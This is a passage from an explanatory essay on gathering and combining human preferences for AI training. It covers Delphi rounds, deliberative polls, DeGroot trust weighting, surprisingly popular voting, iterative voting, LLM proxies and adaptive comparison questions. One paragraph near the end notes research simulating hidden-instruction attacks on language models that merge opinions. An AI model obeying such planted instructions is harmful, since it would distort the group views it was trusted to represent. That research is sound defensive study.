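A developer may not get the same benefit from one round by combining the first answers more cleverly. Navajas and colleagues tried seven rules for combining them, including the median and an average that gave confident people more weight, and the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than all seven. Weighting by confidence is unreliable in any case. Rowe and Wright cite some studies in which people who rated their own expertise highly were more accurate, and several in which they weren't.

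In a second experiment, 100 people in a laboratory rated how much different methods had helped them to agree. They rated sharing arguments and reasoning together highest, with a mean of 7.7 out of 10, and rated averaging their estimates much lower. People may not describe their own discussions accurately, but the ratings fit the finding that none of the simple rules could match the results.

It also mattered that the groups didn't talk to one another. Discussion moved answers closer together within each group but moved the groups' averages further apart, so taking each post-discussion answer from a different group gave 26% less error on average than taking the same number from a few whole groups.

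The same pattern affects how certain a developer can be of an average. Suppose 100 people discuss a question in 20 groups of five, and afterwards the answers within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for 100 independent answers with the same individual spread. The average is therefore only as precise as one from about 33 independent people, and a developer who treats all 100 answers as independent will be overconfident. The average can still be closer to the truth than it would have been without discussion, if discussion has removed a shared mistake.

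In the study by Navajas and colleagues, groups discussed only four questions, all with numerical answers that somebody in a group could partly work out. Comparing two long AI responses is a different task, though one person may notice a factual error in a response and explain it to the others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the study when explaining why its AI debates have panels of only three or four human judges.

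### From facts to preferences

Matters of taste, such as whether a reply should be warm or brisk, can't be checked in any of these ways, but discussion can still make people's preferences better informed. Ana may prefer reply A, with the boiling water, only because she thinks it is safe. When Dev tells her about his windscreen, she may change her preference, though she still wants a clear, unbroken windscreen. People may also learn how a reply affects others. The well-off users who didn't want to read about the Pell Grant might feel differently after hearing from a student who depended on it.

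Deliberative polls try to measure these better-informed preferences. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, first described the method in 1988. Organisers ask a random sample of the public about a policy. They send participants balanced briefing material, then bring them together to talk in small groups with trained moderators and to question experts who disagree with one another. Participants then answer the same questions again, privately. The organisers don't ask them to agree on a recommendation.

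In 2019 a poll called *America in One Room* brought together a representative sample of 526 Americans. Their views generally moved towards the political centre, and the effect lasted at least a year. In polls for Texas electricity companies between 1996 and 1998, participants became considerably more likely to think that energy efficiency and renewable power were worth paying more for.

The change between the two sets of answers combines the effects of reading the briefing, hearing from experts, listening to other participants and having time to think. A single round that included the briefing might produce much of that change at a small fraction of the cost. To find out, organisers could give a second random sample the briefing alone and ask them once. Only the difference between their answers and the full poll's final answers would be evidence that discussion changed people's views. However,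 a briefing can't include answers to objections that its writers didn't foresee.

### A shared left-to-right order

Discussion can also make people's preferences easier to combine without making them agree. Suppose Farah, Gil and Hana rank a short, a medium and a long reply to the windscreen question.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Short | Medium | Long |
| Gil | Medium | Long | Short |
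| Hana | Long | Short | Medium |

Farah and Hana prefer the short reply to the medium one, Farah and Gil prefer the medium one to the long one, and Gil and Hana prefer the long one to the short one. This is a majority cycle, so whichever reply the developer picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. A reward model cannot represent the cycle. Each reply wins three of the nine comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score.

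Hana's ranking causes the problem. She wants either full instructions or just the quick tip, and she thinks the medium reply is neither. Suppose Gil points out that the medium reply keeps the warning about the glass, which the short one leaves out. Hana still likes the long reply best but now ranks medium second and short third. The medium reply then beats each of the others by two votes to one, even though all three people still have different favourites. A reward model also scores it highest, with four wins against three for the long reply and two for the short one.

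After Hana's change, all three rankings are single-peaked. This means the options can be placed in one left-to-right order, here from short to long, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, such an order exists whenever there is an option that nobody ranks last, and that option goes in the middle.

Single-peaked preferences rule out a majority cycle when an odd number of people vote. If the voters line up by their favourite options, from left to right, the middle person's favourite beats any option to its left. The middle person prefers it, and so does everyone further right in the line, because the option on the left is further from their own favourites in the same direction. Together they are a majority. The same argument works for any option to the right, so the middle person's favourite beats every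 other option.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberative polls move people in this direction. Real preferences are rarely all single-peaked, so they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted any one order. In the first table above, that share is two out of three, and it rises to three out of three after Hana's change. In the polls, the share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received less public attention, but agreement on what to do did not generally rise. Cycles become less likely as the share increases, because fewer people have rankings that could complete one.

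A shared order can also come from the organisers. If the briefing describes the choice as short versus long replies, people may rank the replies by length and forget that they cared about tone. Asking participants before the briefing which differences matter to them would help show whether this has happened.

### Information and pressure

Someone who sees that four other people chose A may switch to A because they take the votes as evidence that A is better, or because they don't want to stand out. Psychologists call the first informational influence and the second normative influence. Normative influence can change what people say without changing what they think. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave plainly wrong answers after everyone else in the room had done so. Becker describes a later version in which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) compared people who could see each other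 with people who answered anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group conformed significantly less.

The Zurich students sat alone and earned money only for accuracy, so they had little reason to conform for its own sake. Their answers still converged, probably because they treated other people's estimates as evidence. So removing social pressure doesn't guarantee that feedback will help, because other people's answers can be poor evidence or can repeat the same piece of evidence. If four drivers all saw the same video about boiling water, Ana learns no more from their four votes than she would from one.

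A study can separate these influences by varying what people see and who will see their answers. In an invented example, 400 people have chosen reply B, and the developer randomly divides them into four groups of 100 before asking again.

| What people see before the second vote | How they vote | Number who switch to A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Privately | 14 |
| Most people chose A | Privately | 24 |
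| Most people chose A | In front of the others | 39 |
| Reasons for choosing A, with no votes | Privately | 29 |

The 14 people who switch without seeing anything show how often answers change on their own. Seeing the votes adds 10 switches in private and 25 in public, so the extra 15 people who switch in public are probably responding to pressure. The 10 in private are harder to interpret, since some people want to fit in even when nobody is watching. To find out whether people use the votes as evidence, the developer could tell half of a further group that the votes came from experienced drivers and the other half that they came from people who have never owned a car. If they do, far fewer people should switch when told the votes came from people who have never owned a car.

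Showing reasons leads to 15 more switches in private, but a persuasive reason can be wrong. The developer could include some false or irrelevant reasons and see whether they change answers as often as good ones do. The developer could also ask everyone again privately a few weeks later, without showing the votes or reasons. Changes that came only from pressure should mostly disappear by then, but someone who learned that glass can crack should still know it.

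Labellers may also have a financial reason to conform. If they think the developer checks their work against the majority, following the majority is the safe choice, even when they answer anonymously. The developer could tell them that agreement doesn't affect their pay and, on questions of fact, pay for accuracy as Lorenz and colleagues did.

For matters of taste, there is little reason to show people the votes. If the developer wants to know whether Ana prefers a warm tone, she learns nothing about her own preference from hearing that four others prefer a brisk one. Their reasons may still help her notice something in the reply that she had missed. The developer could first collect reasons from a few people, then show those reasons to new people who each vote once. This still takes two rounds, but each person judges only once, so nobody has an earlier answer to defend.

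## Working out later rounds from answers given once

A developer can sometimes calculate what people would say in a second round instead of holding one. This requires knowing what people would see between the rounds and how they would react. That is possible when the only new information would be other people's answers and the first round asks for a little more than a vote, such as how much each person trusts the others or how they expect the others to vote.

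### Averaging with trust weights

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the simplest calculation in 1974. Suppose Ines, Jack and Kim each rate a reply out of 10 and say how much weight they would give each rating, including their own. Each person's weights add up to 1.

| | First rating | Weight on Ines | Weight on Jack | Weight on Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jack | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
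| Kim | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Ines's next rating is 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8. The same sum gives 5.4 for Jack and 4.6 for Kim. In symbols,

x(t+1) = W x(t)

where x(t) is the list of ratings in round t and W is the table of weights. If everyone keeps the same weights, the next set of ratings is 4.28, 4.92 and 4.60. Each further round cuts the gap between Ines and Jack by 60%, and all three ratings approach 4.6.

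The final figure of 4.6 is a weighted average of the first ratings, in which Ines and Jack each count for 0.4 and Kim for 0.2. The plain mean is 5, because it counts Kim's 7 as much as each of the other ratings. One round that also asks for the weights is therefore enough to find 4.6, provided people update in this way and learn nothing new.

Some groups never settle on one rating. If two people each put all their weight on the other, they swap ratings forever. If a group has two camps that give each other no weight, each camp settles on its own rating. The whole group will converge if everybody gives some weight to the same person, including that person themselves.

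The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later used the same calculation to work out what a group ought to accept. On their view, if Ines gives Jack's opinion some weight but refuses to move towards it, she treats it as worthless after saying that it isn't. The three of them are therefore committed to 4.6 even if they never do the averaging.

The weak point in this argument is that it reuses the same weights. After one step, Kim's 4.6 comes mostly from Ines's and Jack's ratings, so when Ines averages it in, she counts part of her own 2 a second time. If the three ratings were equally good, independent measurements of the same thing, the best estimate would be 5, and further averaging with these weights would move the group away from it.

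Good weights are also hard to collect. Five people have to give 20 weights in total, not counting the ones on their own answers, and 100 people have to give 9,900. It takes less work to ask each person how far they would move towards the group's average. Either way, people may misjudge how they would react, so a developer should hold a real second round with a small sample and compare the results with the calculated ones.

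New information causes a bigger problem, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the first ratings. Suppose the reply recommends boiling water for an icy windscreen, and Kim then hears about a windscreen that cracked and tells the others. All three people might lower their ratings to 1, but no set of weights can turn 2, 6 and 7 into 1. The calculation can therefore replace an exchange of numbers but not an exchange of reasons, which was the more useful kind of feedback in the Delphi experiments.

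### Surprisingly popular answers

A majority can be wrong even when some voters know the right answer. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because it is a large, historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and in a discussion, one of them could tell the others.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a way to use the minority's knowledge in a single round. People vote and also predict how everyone else will vote. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who voted no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore high, and the actual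 vote fell short of it, so the surprisingly popular answer was "no", which is correct.

To see why this works, imagine that 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would vote yes if it weren't. People know both percentages but don't know which case they are in, so they predict something between the two. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual vote is 60%, below those predictions. "Yes" wins a majority in both cases, so we need the predictions to tell that its majority is smaller than it would be if "yes" were true.

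Asking people how confident they are doesn't provide the same information. Prelec and colleagues show this with simplified versions of the Philadelphia question and a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In these versions, everyone reasons perfectly from what they know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
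| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those can get both right. The predictions differ because people start with different background knowledge. In the Philadelphia case, 20 in 21 people would vote yes if the city were the capital, and 2 in 3 would if it weren't. A yes voter, who is 67% sure, therefore predicts that 86% of people will vote yes (2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3). A no voter, who is 83% sure of the opposite, predicts 71%. With twice as many yes voters as no voters, the average prediction is 81%.

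Real people did worse than this ideal, but the method still helped. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

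The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. If everybody predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's answer, so asking for predictions doesn't reduce errors.

For the artworks, the method corrects for an assumption that the voters share. People know that expensive art is rare, so each of them leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that assumption once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a high price needed only about 25% of the votes to win.

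A developer could use this method when labellers judge whether a reply is factually correct. If 60% of drivers say that boiling water is safe on cold glass, but predict on average that 80% will say so, the surprisingly popular answer is that it isn't safe. Fujisaki and colleagues also asked people what they thought the public believed, but averaged the two answers. Averaging would not help here, because both figures are above 50%.

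The method can also pick a wrong answer that would have lost an ordinary vote. Suppose 10% of people believe that de-icer dissolves glass, and the average prediction is that 5% do. The false belief is then surprisingly popular. The method assumes that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false, but here the majority hadn't realised how many people were mistaken. The evidence people have can also be misleading, in which case the method will find the answer that best fits that evidence.

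People can manipulate the result by predicting a low vote for the option they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people using the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that rewards them for predicting accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, people then earn the most by being honest.

### Questions without a true answer

Prelec and colleagues say the method also suits questions that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. This is reasonable if people have evidence about the answer, because the argument about the two possible cases still applies. They say the method suits judgements of artistic merit too, which is harder to defend unless some works really are better than others.

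The argument fails for plain preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm reply and 40% prefer a brisk one, but everyone predicts that only 25% will prefer the brisk one. The brisk reply is surprisingly popular only because people underestimated how many others like brisk replies, which gives the developer no reason to overrule the 60%. The predictions might still be useful, because people who learn that 40% share their taste may be more willing to speak up for it.

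Ranking several replies also poses a practical problem for a developer, because five replies have 120 possible rankings and nobody can predict what share of people will choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to one pair of options at a time, and five replies have only ten pairs. For each option in a pair, the rule multiplies its share of the votes by the share that its supporters expected the other option to get. The option with the higher product wins.

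In the simplified Philadelphia question, "yes" gets 0.67 × 0.14 = 0.10 and "no" gets 0.33 × 0.71 = 0.24, so "no" wins again. The results for separate pairs can form a cycle, as ordinary majorities can, and the developer then needs another rule to break it. As with the original method, a developer should use this only if a correct ranking exists, such as a ranking of replies by number of factual errors.

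### Voting again until nobody wants to switch

People may also vote differently in a later round because they have seen which options can win. Suppose nine people each vote for one of three replies, and ties go to A. Four rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and Lena ranks them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their favorite in the first round, A and B get four votes each and A wins the tie. Lena prefers B to A, so she may switch to B in the next round, and B would then win five to four if no one else changed their vote.

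If everyone votes for their favourite, A and B get four votes each, C gets only Lena's vote, and A wins the tie. Lena likes A least, so when she sees the tally she switches to B, which then wins by five votes to four. Nobody can now get a result they prefer by changing their own vote. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium and the whole procedure iterative voting.

The second round helped only because people could name just one reply on the first ballot. Lena already preferred B to A, but she had no way to show it. If all nine people had ranked the three replies, the developer could have compared them in pairs. B beats A by five votes to four and beats C by eight to one, so it wins without a second round. It also has the highest Borda count, with 13 points to A's 8 and C's 6.

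Iterative voting doesn't always stop. In *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010) studied votes in which each person picks one option and the option with the most votes wins. They found that whether the process stops depends on how ties are broken, whether all votes count equally, and how people choose their next vote. Kavner and Xia (2021) summarise the conditions in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*. With a fixed rule for ties, the process always stops if all votes count equally, only one person changes their vote at a time, and people always switch to the vote that gives them the best result available. If ties are broken at random, it is certain to stop only when everyone starts by voting honestly.

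An example with three people shows why voters have to take turns changing their votes. Mia ranks the replies A, B, C, Noor ranks them B, C, A, and Omar ranks them C, B, A. Each votes for their first choice, so the replies tie, and A wins the tie. Noor prefers C to A, so she switches to C. Omar prefers B to A, so he switches to B. If they switch at the same time, the vote is tied again and A still wins, so they can keep swapping votes forever.

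If Noor moves first, C wins by two votes to one, and no voter can get a better result by changing only their own vote. But Mia and Noor both prefer B to C, and B would also beat A. If Omar moves first, B wins. The result depends on who logs in first, whereas a single round of ranked ballots, counted by comparing the options in pairs, would give B every time.

Among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, such as the Borda count, only two are certain to settle: the one-vote rule above and the veto rule, in which each person votes against one option. In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues (2017) found that none of the main rules that don't use such points is guaranteed to settle when people always make their best available switch. Endless cycles aren't necessarily common, but a developer who lets people revise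 their votes should set a deadline.

### Whether repeated voting gives better results

When people start from honest votes and take turns changing them, only an option that was within one vote of winning the first tally can win in the end, so repeated voting is much less powerful than it looks. Suppose six people rank the replies A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. A leads with six votes, although seven of the 13 people prefer B to A. If one of the three C supporters switches to B, A still wins by six to five. Nobody can change the result alone, so nobody switches. B would win if people submitted these rankings once and the replies were compared in pairs.

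In practice the three C supporters might see the tally and switch together, as voters sometimes do after an opinion poll. The theory leaves this out because it assumes people look only one step ahead and can't coordinate.

Kavner and Xia asked whether the final winner leaves people better off than the winner of the first tally. They gave each person points according to where that person ranked the winner, then added up the points. In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to the number of people. With 300 people and three options, and 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the worst loss under their formula is at least 98 points out of a possible 600. This can happen because an option can narrowly win head to head even though nearly all the people who vote against it rank it last.

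In the average case, though, where every possible ranking is equally likely for every person, repeated voting raises the expected total, whatever order people move in. This is mainly because, when two options are close to winning, repeated voting picks the one that more people prefer, as it did with Lena's vote. But Kavner and Xia show only that the expected gain for the whole group stays above some fixed amount. In a large group the average person may gain very little, partly because such close results become rarer as the group grows. The result also assumes that preferences are spread evenly over all the rankings, and real preferences aren't.

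In one of their examples, nine people vote and three options tie in the first tally. If a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0, the option that wins the tie-break has 7 points in total. Repeated voting ends with an option that has either 9 or 11, depending on the order in which people change their votes. The option with 11 also beats both of the others head to head, so a ranked ballot would have found the best of the three in one round.

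The case for repeated voting is stronger when people vote on several linked questions. Suppose three people decide whether an assistant's replies should include a warning, a worked example and a summary. Each wants a different two of the three, and all of them consider getting all three the worst result. If they vote on each feature separately, every feature passes by two votes to one, and they get all three. After seeing this, any one of them could improve the result by voting against a feature they had supported.

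*Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda* (Grandi, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies votes on two yes-or-no issues at once, where what someone wants on one may depend on the other. Laboratory experiments suggest that people tend to vote optimistically, and that letting them revise their votes may improve the result. One round could also work if people ranked whole combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no features to 1,024 with ten.

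### The revelation principle

The revelation principle, a general result in economics, describes when a single round can replace a longer procedure. If self-interested people reach a certain result under some set of rules, another set of rules can reach the same result by asking them once for their preferences and giving them no reason to lie.

In the proof, each person gives their strategy to a trusted organiser. Suppose the original procedure has ten rounds of bids or votes, and everyone has a strategy that is best for them given what the others do. The organiser asks for their preferences, works out what each strategy would do with those preferences, and plays all ten rounds on their behalf. If Lena could gain by misreporting her preferences to the organiser, she could also have gained in the original procedure by acting like someone with those other preferences. But she was already using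 her best strategy, so she has no reason to lie.

Repeated rounds may still be useful, because the principle assumes that people already know what they want. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, point out that people often have to work out their preferences by thinking or gathering information, and decide how much effort to put into this. A labeller who hasn't checked whether boiling water cracks glass can't report the preference they would have after checking, but a later round may give them a reason to check.

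The principle also does not account for the effort of answering. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, showed that a procedure with several steps can sometimes need far less communication than one that collects everything at the start. For the linked features above, a developer could first ask whether people want a warning, then ask only about the combinations that are still possible. With a single ballot for all ten features, people may have to rank hundreds of combinations that could not win.

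The revelation principle also has more technical limits. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, show that it can fail when people act over several stages and communicate along the way. *A Revelation Principle* (1993) warns that people often misread the principle as guaranteeing that a result is achievable, when it only gives a condition that any achievable result must meet. Even if everyone telling the truth is a stable outcome of the single round, there may be other, worse ones.

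The principle also doesn't directly cover iterative voting as researchers usually study it, because those voters react only to the latest tally, which may not be their best strategy for the whole process. If software collects people's rankings and switches their votes for them, they may still gain by lying. Suppose software votes for Mia, Noor and Omar, and moves Noor's vote first. If Noor reports her true ranking, the software moves her vote to C, and C wins. If she pretends to rank the replies B, A, C, the software leaves her vote where it is, because she seems to prefer A to C. It then moves Omar's vote to B, so Noor's favourite wins.

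### Software that votes for people

In a 2020 post on the internet forum LessWrong, a writer called SDM proposed using software voters to combine human preferences for AI systems. The first step is to learn each person's preferences from what they do and what they approve of. SDM suggests that biases often affect one of these more than the other, so the differences can help separate biases from real preferences. The next step is to build a software proxy for each person, and the proxies then vote repeatedly until they settle on a result.

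SDM proposes repeating the vote because every one-off voting rule has some known flaw. Strategic voting is normally considered one of those flaws, but here the proxies would use it to find a stable result. SDM admits that the method still depends on value judgements, including the decision to count everyone's preferences equally, and that nobody yet knows how to learn one person's preferences reliably.

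As evidence, SDM points to a paper in which simple learning programs vote repeatedly and get sensible results. The description fits Liekah's *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting* (2019), a student report from France that tests the same three kinds of learner. Its software voters answer several linked yes-or-no questions at once. With three questions, each voter has eight possible ballots and a fixed ranking of the eight possible results. After each vote, a voter learns only how good the result was for itself and uses this to estimate the value of the ballot it cast.

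One kind of voter always casts the ballot that has worked best so far. A second does the same but tries a random ballot 10% of the time. The third gives extra weight to ballots it has rarely tried. Liekah ran each election for 2,000 rounds, averaged the results over 500 elections, and measured success by the winner's average Borda score across voters.

The voters that explored usually learned to reach better results, while those that always repeated their best ballot got stuck. But the improvement depended heavily on the settings. Even groups of 15 improved when the reward fell steadily from a voter's first choice to its last, but they barely improved when it halved with each step down the ranking.

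The report shows that voters can improve a group's result without seeing one another's preferences, but not that repeated voting finds anything a single calculation would miss. A computer with all the rankings could calculate the average Borda score of each of the eight results and pick the highest. In an example in the report similar to the three-feature one, voting on each question separately gives a result that scores 0, while checking all eight results finds one that scores 6 out of 7 without any voting rounds.

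Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), whose work Liekah built on, reached a similar conclusion in *Learning agents for iterative voting*. Their software voters learned to make decisions as good as those of well-known voting procedures, which a developer could have used on the same preferences from the start.

This is the main weakness in SDM's proposal. Once the proxies have learned people's preferences, they get no new information from people, however many times they vote, so the whole system is a single-round voting rule that takes in preferences and produces a winner. Kavner and Xia cite a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which implies that with three or more options, every such rule gives some people a reason to lie about their preferences unless one person decides everything. Noor's false ranking is an example. Simulating the votes doesn't avoid this problem, and it makes the result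 depend on details that few people would think to check, such as who moves first or how often the proxies experiment.

Repeated voting by proxies could still help if people wanted to keep their preferences private, or if there were too many options to check one by one. For example, thirty linked questions have over a billion possible results. Proxies could also save people time. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) suggests that "voting avatars" could handle the constant communication that some voting methods need. In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025), the software only suggests voting strategies to people deciding how to spend a public budget.

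### Comparing simulated participants with real ones

SDM wrote before developers could easily give a language model a description of someone and ask it to answer on their behalf. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and had given details such as their age, sex, location and political orientation. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on some of these choices, then tested how well the models predicted the rest.

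The language models predicted individual choices more accurately than a rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. When the researchers took a random sample of participants and used a language model to fill in missing answers, they also estimated the full group's preferences more accurately than from the sample alone. The models included GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, all of which are now old, so newer models might do better.

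This is useful evidence that a developer can ask each person fewer questions. But a rule that always follows the party line is easy to beat, since few people agree with a candidate on everything. The language models also predicted only answers that people had given in the original round. A simulated later round would have to predict how people change their minds after seeing a new argument. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements, also relies on predictions of how people will vote, though real people then judge the drafts.

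A high overall accuracy can hide a failure to predict these changes. In an invented example, 100 people vote 60 to 40 for reply B. After they all hear a new argument, 20 of the B voters switch to A, which then wins 60 to 40. A simulation that assumes nobody will change gets 80 of the 100 people right but predicts the wrong winner. Another simulation correctly predicts 12 of the 20 switches but also predicts that 10 other B voters will switch, and they don't. It gets only 82 people right, yet it predicts that A will win 62 to 38, which is close to the real result. A developer should therefore hold a real second round with some of the participants and check whether the simulation predicted both who changed and the group's result.

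A simulation can also pick the wrong winner if it gets one group's answers wrong more often than another's. Suppose 55% of people prefer reply X and 45% prefer Y. If the proxies get 20% of both groups wrong, X still wins with 53%. If they get 20% of X's supporters wrong but only 5% of Y's, X drops to 46% and loses. Adding more proxies or letting them vote again wouldn't correct this, so a developer should compare the error rates for different groups before using simulated votes.

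Proxies that read and write text are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in what they read. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on language models that combine people's opinions into a group statement, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. How well the attacks worked depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the style of persuasion used.

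## Choosing the next question from earlier answers

A second round can be useful even if nobody changes their mind, because the developer can use the first answers to ask better questions. This is called adaptive questioning, and its main benefit is that people have to answer fewer questions.

### Finding one person's limit

Suppose a developer wants to know the longest reply, from 1 to 16 sentences, that Priya will accept. She accepts every reply up to her limit and rejects anything longer. The developer assumes that everyone accepts a one-sentence reply, which leaves 15 possible questions, from "Is a reply of 2 sentences acceptable?" to "Is a reply of 16 sentences acceptable?"

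If the developer has to choose every question in advance, all 15 are necessary. Without the question about 7 sentences, for example, the developer couldn't tell a limit of 6 from a limit of 7.

With two rounds, the developer can first ask about 5, 9 and 13 sentences. Priya accepts 5 and 9 but rejects 13, so her limit is from 9 to 12. The developer then asks about 10, 11 and 12, for a total of six questions. With four rounds, the developer can halve the range each time. Priya accepts 9, rejects 13, rejects 11 and accepts 10, so her limit is 10. Four questions is the minimum, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight limits.

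| Rounds | Questions needed for 16 levels | Questions needed for 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 999 |
| 2 | 6 | 62 |
| 3 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 |

Most of the saving comes with the second round. The number of rounds may not matter to Priya, since software can choose each question as soon as she answers the last one, so she can finish in one sitting. Extra rounds cause longer delays when the next question depends on other people's answers or on a model that takes hours to retrain.

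The developer could also just ask Priya for her limit. That works if she knows it, but she may not know how a ten-sentence reply feels until she sees one.

Asking fewer questions makes mistakes harder to notice. If Priya rejects 9 sentences by accident, the halving method gives a limit of 8, and all her answers look consistent. If the developer asked all 15 questions, they would see that she rejected 9 sentences but accepted 10.

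### Comparisons with uncertain answers

When people choose between two replies, the same person may answer differently next time, so one answer cannot rule out half of the possibilities. Some comparisons still tell the developer more than others. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, measures this with Fisher information, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from a given number of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the gap between two scores is

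p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the person picks the first reply. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. At 99% it is about 0.01, so it takes about 25 such comparisons to learn as much as from one even one.

However, a prediction of 50% can mean two things. The model may be confident that Priya is torn between the replies, in which case her answer is random and the developer learns nothing from it. Or she may have a firm preference that the model can't yet predict. If the developer thinks it equally likely that she would pick the first reply 95% of the time or 5% of the time, her answer provides about 0.7 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1. The course therefore recommends questions where the model is uncertain but the person can answer clearly.

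A developer choosing several questions at once also has to avoid near-copies. Suppose a reward model scores replies by their length and warmth, with an unknown weight on each. One common rule picks the pair with the highest value of

log(1 + p(1 − p) × x′Σx)

where x lists how the two replies differ in length and warmth, and Σ describes the current uncertainty about the weights. If both weights have a variance of 1 and p is 50%, a pair that differs by 2 units of length and not at all in warmth scores 0.69. After one such comparison, a second one like it scores only 0.41, while a pair that differs by 2 units of warmth still scores 0.69. The developer should ask about warmth next.

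This formula depends on people's earlier answers only through p. A developer can therefore avoid near-copies in a single round by choosing pairs that differ in a variety of ways. The developer needs earlier answers only to aim for even comparisons, and a rough guess at p may be good enough for that.

### Finding the best of many replies

To rank 16 replies without error in one round, a developer needs comparisons of all 120 pairs, because only a direct comparison can show the order of two replies that are next to each other in the ranking. If each question can depend on earlier answers, a standard sorting method needs at most 49 comparisons.

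Real answers are noisy, so a developer needs repeated comparisons. Suppose there are 64 replies and a budget of 6,400 comparisons. In a single round, the developer can compare each reply 100 times, each time with a randomly chosen rival, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With two rounds, the developer could compare each reply 50 times, drop the 48 with the lowest win rates, and give each of the other 16 a further 200 comparisons. The second-round comparisons alone reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points, but the developer might drop the best reply after the first round.

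Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, worked out how much each extra round can save. They treat every reply as a biased coin whose chance of heads is its chance of beating a random rival. This is its Borda score, rescaled, so the method needs no assumption such as the Bradley-Terry model about how people choose. Their theorem says that a developer can find the best k of n replies in r rounds, with a chance of error of at most δ, using a number of comparisons on the order of

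(n / Δ²) × (log⁽ʳ⁾ n + log(k/δ))

Here Δ is the gap between the win rates of the k-th best reply and the one ranked just below it, and log⁽ʳ⁾ n means taking the logarithm r times, starting from n and stopping at 1. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that there is a gap and that the developer knows a minimum size for it, which is rarely true of real replies. It also assumes that a round can include any number of comparisons.

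For one winner among 65,536 replies and a 5% chance of error, the bracket is 20.3 with one round, 8.3 with two, 6.3 with three and 5.3 with four (using logarithms to base 2). The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures show only roughly how the number of comparisons changes. Again, the second round saves the most. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when k is small, and that five rounds are enough for any realistic number of replies. With 16 replies, a second round saves less, lowering the bracket from 8.3 to 6.3.

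These figures are for the hardest case, in which the other replies are nearly as good as the winners. If many replies are clearly bad, a developer can drop them after a few comparisons and save more. Nobody yet knows the minimum number of rounds needed to get the full benefit of dropping replies early.

A developer who drops a reply from contention should still compare the remaining replies with it. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, leaving out Z changed the Borda winner from Y to X, so removing Z completely between rounds would change the result as well as the questions.

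### Asking each person only once

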